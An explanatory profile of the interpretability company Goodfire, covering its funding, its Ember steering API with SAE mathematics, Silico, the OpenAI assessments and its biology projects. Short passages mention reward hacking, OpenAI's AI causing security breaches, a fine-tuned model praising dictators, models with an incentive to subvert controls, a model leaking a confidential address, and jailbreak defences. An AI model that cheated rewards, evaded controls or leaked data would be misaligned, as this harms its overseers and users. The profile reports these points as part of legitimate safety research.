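# Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the Ember platform

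## The company, its funding and what it sells

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that works on interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal computations represent and do. It sells tools for inspecting and changing those computations. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded the company in June 2024. Its first product, Ember, let outside developers examine and adjust two of Meta's openly available Llama language models. Its current product, Silico, is a platform on which an AI agent runs interpretability experiments on a customer's own model.

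Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors have to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its mission in the 2025 version of its *About Us* was to "deeply understand and thoughtfully design superintelligent AI". By May 2026, Goodfire described its mission as building "the next generation of safe and powerful AI", with understanding as the means.

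Most companies that use a language model give it instructions (prompting) or train it further on examples of the behaviour they want (fine-tuning), then test its output. Neither method requires knowing how the model works internally. Goodfire's business depends on customers being willing to pay for that knowledge, even though prompting and fine-tuning are cheap and often work.

### What the tools look at

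A neural network is made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from earlier in the network, combines them, and outputs a number for each piece of the input, which in a language model is a word or part of a word. Training repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections between neurons to improve the network's outputs. The neurons end up responding to whatever helps, without anyone specifying what that should be.

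Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input, and they hold the information the model has computed so far about the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes them as rich in information about the computation but opaque to a human reader. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something a person can name, such as formal tone. The pattern is usually a combination, with some neurons more active and others less active in fixed proportions. The more strongly the pattern for formal tone is present, the more formal the text.

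Most neurons don't carry just one feature. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. Ho explained in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, that training compresses a vast amount of text into a comparatively small network, so each layer has to encode more concepts than it has room to keep separate. For example, the outputs of two neurons can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Three concepts can each have their own direction on that sheet, a third of a turn apart, but then neither neuron represents only one concept. The concepts also interfere with each other, so a reading taken for one shifts a little whenever another is present. This interference is tolerable if most concepts are absent from most text.

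A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network used to try to undo the sharing. It learns to rewrite activations as a sum of features from a large dictionary, and is trained to keep that sum close to the original activations while using few dictionary entries. The entries have no labels at first, so researchers (or, more often now, another language model) look at the passages in which an entry is active and propose what they have in common. Ho credits a group at Apollo Research led by Lee Sharkey, who later joined Goodfire, with first applying the method to language models, and thinks the field has "mostly" resolved superposition. That is a generous reading, because an SAE reproduces the activations only approximately, and a label is a guess about what a feature does until someone tests it.

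Feature steering is one such test, and was also the first thing Goodfire sold. It changes a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. If strengthening the supposed formal-tone feature makes the prose stiffer, that is some evidence that the label is correct.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that reads activations to detect a property, such as the presence of personal data. It needs examples with and without the property, but no dictionary. In September 2026 Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, where an AI agent earns its training reward by cheating at the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents them as a way to catch the behaviour in real time. Probes use little enough compute to run on everything a model does, but their simplicity is awkward for Goodfire's prospects because a customer with access to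 a model's activations could train one without the company.

### The founders and their backers

Ho and Balsam came from hiring software. Ho started RippleMatch in 2016, after a frustrating job search as a final-year student at Yale, and ran it for seven years. Balsam was its founding engineer and later its head of AI. According to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, both left in 2023 because they had come to think that reducing the risks of AI was the most important thing they could work on. That December, Ho made the case for companies much like Goodfire on the forum LessWrong. He argued that for-profit companies could scale faster than non-profits and bring new money into AI safety, and that start-ups working on short-term safety problems would put themselves in a position to work on long-term ones.

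McGrath, who supplied the scientific expertise, had co-founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-written a paper on extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and teaching them to a grandmaster. He left Google in March 2024 for South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to do next, and met Ho and Balsam after writing a document that matched many of their views. As of about August 2025, Contrary Research listed Ho as chief executive, Balsam as chief technology officer and McGrath as chief scientist. The August 2026 company profile in AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* listed the same titles.

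Goodfire's first funding was a $7 million seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. Contrary Research dates the round to August 2024, but SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) places it six months before April 2025, which would be October 2024. Lightspeed justified the investment by arguing that interpretability would become a basic component on which other AI software is built.

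On 17 April 2025 Goodfire announced a $50 million Series A led by Menlo Ventures. Goodfire said in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that it would use the money to expand its research and develop Ember with customers. The investors were backing the team as much as the product. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) emphasizes the researchers. Besides McGrath and Sharkey, Goodfire had hired Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic.

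On 5 February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million in its third round, three times the size of its second, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and new investors included Salesforce Ventures, DFJ Growth and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The three rounds total $207 million. By the third round, the company's plans had moved on from Ember. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a "model design environment" with two uses. One is intentional design, Goodfire's name for using interpretability to guide what a model learns in training. The other is scientific discovery, which means extracting knowledge about biology or materials that a model has learned but scientists do not yet have. The company also promised to keep funding basic research and wrote that it was beginning to put more effort into training in particular.

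### Anthropic's several roles

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invested in Goodfire's Series A. Menlo Ventures called this Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, but neither Menlo nor Goodfire gave the size of the stake. Anthropic and Menlo also jointly lead the Anthology Fund, which invests in young AI companies and had joined Goodfire's seed round. Goodfire was the first company from that fund to reach a full Series A. In the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability (the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks) "among the best bets" for making models understandable. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among its Series B investors, though the list ends with "and others".

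Anthropic also has an interpretability team, whose recent work has mixed implications for Goodfire. For years the team mainly sought a complete account of how networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that it had turned towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was a worry that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less over time, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. If that is right, the cheaper alternative to Goodfire's methods is getting worse, which would be very good for its business.

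But a laboratory that reaches this conclusion can do the work in-house and give the results away. Natural language autoencoders, developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, are a direct alternative to the SAE dictionary. One copy of a model turns activations into a written description, a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone, and the two train together until the descriptions contain enough information to do so. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, then published the training code and trained versions for popular open models. Anyone can use these to start reading those models' activations and pay only for the computing.

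### The bet, and a doubt about it

Ho's case to customers starts with how they are likely to use AI. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Ho imagined models running a power grid or making large investment decisions, and asked how anyone would know they were fit for it. One approach is to treat the model as a black box, run many tests and look at its track record. Ho compared this to approving a drug on clinical trials alone, when one could also study what the drug does in the body's cells. Understanding how a model works internally might help predict its behavior in situations nobody thought to test.

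In the same conversation, Roelof Botha of Sequoia objected that people have made good use of many medicines and machines without understanding the science underneath. Ho conceded much of this. Early engineers scaled up the steam engine by building larger boilers and raising the pressure, which started the Industrial Revolution but also caused explosions. Ho said engines became much safer and better only with thermodynamics. He accepts that black-box AI can go "really, really far", and his claim is about what comes after that.

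Ho's evidence that customers are already near that point was a result from the researcher Owain Evans's group. They fine-tuned a model on computer code with security holes, and it began praising dictators and talking of enslaving humanity in conversations that had nothing to do with code. A company that fine-tunes a model for a narrow purpose could likewise get behavior it did not ask for. But the example gives less support to interpretability than it seems to, because Evans's group found the problem by asking the model questions and reading its answers, a black-box method. A better example would be one in which looking inside a model revealed a fault that a reasonable amount of testing had missed, or fixed one that further fine-tuning could not.

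Goodfire is also betting that an independent firm should do this work. It can apply methods from language models to DNA models and vice versa, and Ho argues that research across many laboratories and kinds of model moves faster than research inside one laboratory. Its natural customers are companies that train specialised models and have no interpretability staff. But Goodfire needs access to a model to read its activations, so it can study the largest developers' closed models only as far as those developers allow.

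Leonard Bereska, who co-wrote a 2024 review of mechanistic interpretability, describes what Goodfire offers less flatteringly, saying it adds "precision to the alchemy". Ho has himself called present-day training "witchcraft", so the disagreement is over whether Goodfire's tools turn it into engineering. Bereska's remark suggests that they improve measurement without supplying the underlying theory, like a better pressure gauge for Ho's steam engine. Such tools can still be worth buying, but their value today depends on whether they work better than the ones a customer already has, not on the promise of a future science of AI.

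### From Ember to Silico

Ember, launched in December 2024, was a hosted API that other people's software could call over the internet. Goodfire ran the Llama models on its own machines and charged customers $0.35 per million tokens (words or parts of words) processed by the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger, according to Contrary Research. Any developer could try it for a few dollars. Goodfire closed the public API in February 2026, the same month as its Series B.

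Silico followed in April 2026. Goodfire pitches it to different customers, companies that train or fine-tune their own models, and offers separate versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. The central component is an agent that Goodfire calls the "model neuroscientist". A user gives the agent a research goal, and it plans experiments, runs them across a cluster of computers, monitors their progress, and returns results that the user can inspect. According to AI Engineer, its tools include probes, sparse autoencoders, causal analysis (which checks whether an internal pattern drives an output) and data attribution (which traces a behaviour to the training examples behind it).

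Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* lists mostly diagnostic uses. A customer might want to know whether a model that predicts disease from scans has learned about the disease or only about how one hospital takes its scans, or might ask for a "health check" that looks for parts of the network that training has left underused. Goodfire also advertises better predictions, and models that generalise further from the same amount of data or less, but gives no measurements for these on the product page.

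Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 per seat per month, or $120,000 a year for ten seats. *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Balsam, compares this with Goodfire's other line of business, research engagements in which its own engineers work on a customer's model. Those can easily reach seven figures. The host, Nathan Labenz, reported that Goodfire also planned special pricing and grants for safety researchers.

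A Silico subscription largely buys labour. Silico began as Goodfire's internal tool, and its selling point is that it does work customers would otherwise have to hire people for, such as managing computing clusters and judging which experiment to run next. Many of the underlying methods are public, so Silico has to outperform not only a well-written prompt, as Ember did, but also a capable general-purpose coding agent that a customer directs to the published literature. Goodfire's advantage over such an agent would have to come from unpublished methods or from experience built into Silico's own agent, and outsiders can see little of either.

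### OpenAI comes calling

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire that summer, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price in that headline is at least four times the valuation at which investors had funded Goodfire in February. A companion piece, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reported that the talks were about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's disputed work. No sale followed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, summarised the reporting as saying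 that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise.

On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations whose staff would work with it to examine its models and safeguards. The other three, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, specialise in evaluating AI systems. All four can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

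Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, with the main objective of "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish findings as the collaboration progresses. By contrast, Apollo Research is conducting an independent review, in which a team of six will spend four months judging specific claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. Transluce's six-week pilot, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is also an independent review,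 intended for both the public and the company.

Mowshowitz welcomed the extra help with interpretability but wrote that the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". This seems right as a concern about independence. Goodfire's first task is to help OpenAI debug its training runs, which is not an auditor's job, and it has a further interest in the outcome because it sells the platform it will be using. The description also reflects fairly well on Goodfire's business, since the company set out to win contract work from developers. One of the largest has now given its researchers access to models that outsiders cannot normally inspect. Goodfire's promised publications could begin to show whether the researchers find anything that OpenAI's ordinary monitoring would have missed.

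## Ember: steering Llama through its internal features

Goodfire first let the public try feature steering in September 2024, three months before Ember, through a chat interface for Meta's Llama-3-8B. Users could talk to the model, see which features had contributed to a word in its reply, and turn those features up or down. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains the method, which the company later used in Ember, with few changes, on newer and larger models.

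### Building the dictionary

Goodfire ran Llama on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, and recorded the activations in the residual stream at layer 19 of 32. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Goodfire also tried ordinary web text, but the resulting features were less useful in chat. It guessed that many of the features controlling the style of a reply are active on the special markers that structure a conversation, which web pages don't have.

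Goodfire then trained an SAE on the recordings. For each token, the SAE's encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature values $h$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Training sets the numbers in $W_{enc}$ and $b_{enc}$, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}$$

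Each feature has one column of $W_{dec}$, which is its direction in the activations. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a constant. Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature values times $\beta$. It pushes the SAE to leave most features at zero. A larger $\beta$ means fewer active features but a worse reconstruction, so Goodfire had to tune $\beta$.

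To label a feature, Goodfire collected passages that activated it to varying degrees and asked Anthropic's Claude what they had in common. It scored each label by whether a language model could use the label to tell a passage that activated the feature from one that did not. In a harder version, the model had to pick the passage that activated the feature from four, where the other three came from features with similar labels.

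These tests check whether a label describes the text that activates a feature, but a customer who wants to steer the model needs to know how the feature affects the output. Goodfire found that a feature's effect can differ from what its activating text suggests. Many of the most influential features activate on punctuation or special markers, where the model seems to store information about the preceding text. Claude tended to label these as punctuation features.

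### Changing one feature

The preview therefore also ranked features by their effect on the next word. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Goodfire subtracted the average logit from the chosen token's logit and calculated how much a slight change in each feature would shift the difference. Subtracting the average filters out features that raise every token's score at once. The interface showed the features with the largest totals across the conversation, and the user could pick one to change.

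The SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so replacing the real activations with it would damage the model even before any steering. Goodfire avoided this by keeping the error. If $\epsilon$ is whatever the SAE failed to capture, the real activations are

$$x = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec} + \epsilon$$

Steering changes the value of one feature, $i$, from $h_i$ to $\tilde{h}_i$ and leaves the other features, the constant and $\epsilon$ as they were. Subtracting the old activations from the new ones cancels everything that stayed the same, which gives

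$$\tilde{x} = x + (\tilde{h}_i - h_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The new activations are the old ones plus the change in the feature times its decoder direction. The model then runs its remaining layers on $\tilde{x}$ as usual.

In a made-up example, a network has only three activations, currently (1, 2, −0.5), and a formal-tone feature with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Raising the feature from 0 to 5 adds 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3, 0, 4), so the new activations are (4, 2, 3.5). The result would be the same even if the SAE reconstructed the original activations badly.

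Leaving the error alone does not prevent side effects. Suppose the same toy network also represents an unrelated concept along the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The change raises the reading along that direction from 0.8 to 4.0, because the two directions overlap. Superposition makes overlaps like this normal. Later layers will respond to the unrelated concept as if it were present in the text, and the disturbance grows with the size of the push.

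Goodfire capped each feature's value, in both the positive and negative directions, at the highest value it reached in the labelling data. An SAE never produces negative values itself, but setting a feature to a negative value can suppress a behaviour. Some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Goodfire conjectured that the model builds some concepts over several layers, so that a change at layer 19 affects only part of them. Suppressing a behaviour was harder than adding one. SAEs often learn several "echo" features for similar text, because the sparsity penalty is the same for two features at half strength as for one at full strength. Turning up one echo was usually enough to add a behaviour, but suppressing it often meant turning down several.

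### What Ember added

Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December 2024 with SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Ho had made the case for buying it the month before in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. Ho argued that a developer could increase conciseness a little or a lot and keep separate settings for ten groups of customers without maintaining ten prompts or collecting training data. Ho called steering "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning", but accepted that it cannot teach a model new facts. Some of this undersells prompting, since a prompt can also ask for an answer of 50 words or 200, but software can adjust a number more easily than a paragraph of instructions.

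The main convenience at launch was Auto Steer, which chooses features and their strengths from a short description such as "be funny". It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them, and optimises those features' values. Developers who wanted more control could search the feature labels or compare two sets of their own conversations, as Goodfire's *Quickstart* explains. They could also make one feature depend on another. In the documentation's example, the model tells jokes only when it is talking like a pirate, and stops generating if the pirate features get too strong.

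In a 2025 talk, *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Mark Bissell of Goodfire showed how a developer might use Ember to debug a prompt. Bissell gave Llama an email address and told it to keep the address confidential. The model agreed, then revealed the address as soon as he asked. Bissell inspected the word "confidential" and found a feature for sensitive information. When he raised the feature by about 60%, the model refused. The example supports Goodfire's case for steering because an instruction in the prompt had just failed, but the demonstration showed only one refusal, and Bissell did not try a better-worded prompt.

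Goodfire was most excited about using conditional steering against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When Ember detected the features of a jailbreak, it turned up the model's refusal feature. Goodfire tested this on jailbreak prompts from the StrongREJECT dataset and said it drastically improved robustness "without affecting performance, latency or cost". Its documentation page, *Jailbreak Resistance*, repeats the claim without figures.

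Earlier research gave reason to doubt the claim about performance. A month before the launch, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* that steering Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini towards refusal made it harder to jailbreak but lowered its scores on general benchmarks. In a later summary of the work, O'Brien reports the same trade-off on Llama 3.1 8B, one of Ember's two models, with losses in factual recall and reasoning, and suggests conditional steering as a possible remedy. Goodfire's design was therefore a sensible response to a known problem, since a condition that detects jailbreaks accurately would leave ordinary requests alone. How well it worked depends on how often the condition fires by mistake, and Goodfire's announcement does not give that rate.

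More recent evidence is more favourable to SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a defence that compares a model's features on the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, then steers the features that differ. Across four models and twelve kinds of attack, it balanced safety and usefulness at least as well as defences that work on the raw activations. This supports using SAEs for this task, but doesn't show how steering compares with further safety training.

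Developers could also use Ember's features to classify text. Goodfire built a small decision tree that classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy, using three features: "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". A person can read such a classifier and see why it gave an answer. Goodfire also suggested that it might be faster and cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning a model, but the announcement didn't include the accuracy of either method on the same data.

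### Removing features and releasing the SAEs

The chat data that made the SAEs good at steering also contained graphic descriptions of crimes, and the SAEs learned features for them. Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the 8B model's SAE and 3.5% from the 70B model's, according to its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. These figures include "dead" features, which never activate, so they don't show how much of either SAE was harmful. Ember also filtered users' inputs and the models' outputs. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath invited safety researchers to apply for access to the removed features.

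On 10 January 2025 Goodfire released both SAEs for anyone to download. According to *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, an average of 91 features are active per token in the 8B model's SAE, which reads layer 19, and 121 in the 70B model's SAE, which reads layer 50.

### The pirate test

In a published test of steering on the 70B model, Goodfire asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. It had Claude score each answer from 0 to 100 for being coherent and sounding like a pirate.

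At a strength of 0.4, a few pirate phrases appeared, and at about 0.5 the style shifted completely. At 0.6, most of the facts were still correct, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1, many facts were wrong, and the model had started giving measurements in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but Claude still gave the answer a high score. Goodfire wrote that it did not know how steering damages factual recall.

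Goodfire deserves credit for publishing this result, because it raises doubts about the company's other evaluations. Goodfire had judged the steering quality of its SAEs in a similar way, by having Claude score answers for coherence and relevance. A grader that overlooks factual errors can make strong steering look better than it is, so a fairer test needs questions with known answers.

### An outside test of Auto Steer

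In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models, using three from each of its 57 subjects. They wrote 14 style requests, such as "funny", "concise and direct" or "misleading and ambiguous", and had both of Ember's models reason through every question under four conditions: the question alone, the question with the style request added to the prompt, the question with Auto Steer set to produce the style, and the question with both. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded each answer's style and coherence on a five-point scale, and the researchers scored accuracy against the answer key.

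| Model | Measure | Question alone | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Requested behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| | Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| | Accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Requested behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| | Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| | Accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Auto Steer changed the models' behaviour more than prompting did, but it also made them much less accurate. On the 8B model, accuracy was 46% with Auto Steer and 66% with prompting; on the 70B, it was 73% and 87%. Some of the gap came from responses that never gave a valid answer. Accuracy suffered most with styles far from the normal tone of an exam answer. Steering the 8B model to be "educational and accessible" cut its accuracy to 25%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions, while steering it to be concise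 left accuracy at 61%.

Sprejer and colleagues blame the steering rather than the requested styles, since prompting for the same styles did not lower accuracy. I'm less sure this comparison isolates the effect of steering, because prompting barely changed the 70B model's behaviour, from 3.09 to 3.11. A prompt strong enough to make the model funny while answering a chemistry question might also lower accuracy somewhat. But it probably would not make the 8B model nearly incoherent, as steering did, so steering must account for much of the damage.

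Sprejer had run a smaller comparison in January 2025, using 10 behaviours and 30 mostly open-ended prompts for each. Prompting matched or beat Auto Steer at producing the target behaviours in that test too, and Auto Steer again made the answers less coherent. On the 70B model, Auto Steer also did worse than a simpler method in which a language model picked three features from a list of ten search results. Auto Steer's poor results may therefore come partly from how it chooses features.

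Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give a stronger reason to separate the tool from the technique. They returned to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which SAE steering had done worse than a set of simple methods. By choosing and labelling features with a supervised procedure, they brought SAEs close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. The result is encouraging for SAEs but less so for Ho's original pitch, because supervision requires some of the data collection that steering was supposed to avoid.

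Sprejer and colleagues also tested only the default strength. As steering strength increased in the pirate test, the style appeared well before most of the facts went wrong, so a weaker setting might have preserved more accuracy. Their results cover only two older Llama models and style requests on exam questions, an unusual setting for a motivational tone. They did not test conditional steering, jailbreak defence or classification. Still, for a developer who typed a request into Auto Steer and accepted the default settings, adding a line to the prompt was safer.

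### Withdrawal

Goodfire's own staff came to a similar view of the early product. In a February 2026 interview, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, head of product Myra Deng said that steering in the first API "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". Goodfire had gone back to researching better methods, and Deng wanted steering to be useful for more than changes of style. In the same interview, Bissell steered Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, to use Gen Z slang while it looked for a bug in code. This was again a change of style, but the model could still use its coding tools, which suggests that steering need not disrupt a larger model's work.

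That month Goodfire announced, in notices added to its older posts, that it had deprecated the SAE demo and API. The notices include no reason, and Deng did not link the closure to steering's performance. By then Goodfire was using the name Ember for more than the Llama service. In April 2025 it had described Ember as a general-purpose interpretability platform for many kinds of model, a role Silico later took over.

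The SAEs remained usable after the API ended. Goodfire's model card for the 70B version had sent users to Ember for the feature labels, but Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features, announced in its *fall update* that it was offering its own automatically generated labels for that SAE and letting visitors run the model with it.

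## Work for customers: Evo 2, Alzheimer's markers and Rakuten

Any developer could try Ember, but Goodfire's larger projects have been with individual organisations that had their own model or problem. Only some of these are customers. Goodfire presents Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, as a customer, and *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* is its "customer story" about Prima Mente, which builds AI models for detecting brain disease. The Arc Institute, a non-profit that develops AI models of DNA, and the Mayo Clinic are research partners, although Goodfire disclosed that Mayo has a financial interest in the technology. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* lists Arc, Mayo and Prima Mente together without any contract terms, so being listed there is not evidence that an organisation pays.

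### What Evo 2 learned about DNA

Arc released its DNA model, Evo 2, in February 2025. It works much like a language model, but predicts the next letter of DNA. It was trained on more than 9 trillion letters from all the main branches of life. Arc and Goodfire wanted to know what biology the model had learned. Goodfire also hoped to steer the model towards new sequences with chosen properties.

According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the team trained SAEs on several layers of the 7-billion-parameter version and concentrated on layer 26 of 32, which had the most interesting biological features on first inspection. That layer is later than the one Goodfire had used in the smaller Llama model. Goodfire tentatively suggests that because DNA has only four letters, the model needs fewer layers at the end to choose between them.

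The labelling method also had to change. Claude had labelled Llama's features by reading text, but even experts struggle to read raw DNA. Biologists have already marked the known structures in many genomes, so the researchers started from a known structure and searched for a feature that matched it. Mukherjee, who wrote an explanation of this approach for other interpretability researchers, calls it "concept-first".

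To find a feature for prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into a bacterium's DNA, the researchers collected stretches of DNA that contained a prophage with ordinary bacterial DNA on either side. They compared each feature's average activation inside and outside the prophage and picked the feature with the largest difference. Similar searches found features for the parts of DNA that code for proteins, for several kinds of RNA, and for the helices and sheets that proteins fold into. The helix and sheet features are the most impressive, because a protein's shape is several steps removed from the DNA letters that Evo 2 takes as input.

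The prophage feature also activated on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep from past infections. It stayed active when the researchers scrambled the spacers, so it wasn't just responding to viral sequences that the model had memorised. These activations make the feature less reliable for finding prophages, since CRISPR spacers are not prophages.

Outsiders have been able to test the feature because the SAE is free to download from the page *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The feature averaged 0.636, with clean signals in some genomes and noisy or misplaced ones in others. An ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680. geNomad, a conventional prophage-finding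 tool whose annotations Arc and Goodfire had used to find the feature, scored about 0.11 higher than the classifier.

One feature from an SAE trained without labels came remarkably close to a classifier built for the task, but geNomad is still the better tool for finding prophages. The SAE is more useful for learning what Evo 2 represents, and other researchers have had encouraging results using SAEs this way. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compared SAE features with Evo 2's raw activations on 55 concepts from human genomics. The SAE features were easier to interpret on 42 of them. Arc and Goodfire's own work has also passed peer review. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) announced its publication in *Nature* and named Goodfire among the collaborators.

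Steering has progressed less. Goodfire reported only "early signs of life" and said that steering Evo 2 was considerably more complex than steering a language model. It argued that steering would matter more for Evo 2, because nobody can write instructions for a model that "only speaks nucleotide". That is a better reason to steer than Ember's users had, since they could add a line to the prompt instead. But Arc could also design sequences without steering, by having Evo 2 generate many continuations and keeping the ones that separate prediction models scored best.

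### Looking for the tree of life

In August 2025 Goodfire published *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, which looked for one large structure instead of many separate features. Biologists arrange species in a tree, where the length of the branches between two species reflects how far their DNA has diverged. Goodfire tested whether species close on this tree are also close inside the model.

For each of more than 2,400 species of bacteria, it sampled regions of 4,000 DNA letters, covering about 5% of the genome, and ran them through Evo 2. It averaged the activations at layer 24 over the second half of each region, where the model had enough context, and then averaged across regions. This turned each species into a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

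Straight-line distances between these points rose with evolutionary distance, but not linearly. Goodfire explained this by proposing that the points lie on a curved surface, called a manifold. Straight-line distance is misleading on such a surface, just as a straight line from London to Sydney passes through the Earth and understates the length of the journey. Goodfire linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between species along those links. The lengths of these routes had a correlation of 0.78 with evolutionary distance, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Goodfire then trained a projection to compress each point to ten numbers while making the angles between species match their evolutionary distances. The correlation rose to 0.98 when tested on whole branches of the tree held out from training.

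Jake Yukich and a colleague tried to reproduce this in October 2025, with four and a half days and one graphics processor. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) reports the same pattern, but much weaker, with a correlation of 0.38 for the routes and 0.50 for the projection. The projection result falls further short of Goodfire's than it appears to, because they tested the projection on the same species they had trained it on, which normally raises the correlation. They suspect the weaker results come from their choice of species, which they took from three files of Evo 2's training data and which may have covered the tree unevenly. Goodfire had not specified which species it used, or several other settings. The replication makes it likely that the structure is real, but does not confirm the 0.98 figure.

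It is also unclear where the structure comes from. Related bacteria tend to have similar proportions of the letters G and C and similar frequencies of short sequences. Averaging over a genome preserves these statistics, so a model that tracked only them would still place many related species near each other. Some of Evo 2's training data also had each species' place in the tree written into the sequence at intervals, so the model may not have worked out the relationships from DNA alone. Calculating the same distances directly from letter frequencies would be a useful control for measuring how much Evo 2 adds.

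### From a blood test to a biomarker

Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, could help detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample about as well as leading protein tests, but the company did not know which signals the model used. It needed a short list of biomarkers to validate in experiments as a step toward approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on DNA from cells and on the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Its data included methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente added a second network that combines Pleiades' activations for a person's many fragments into one prediction. Prima Mente trained this network on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

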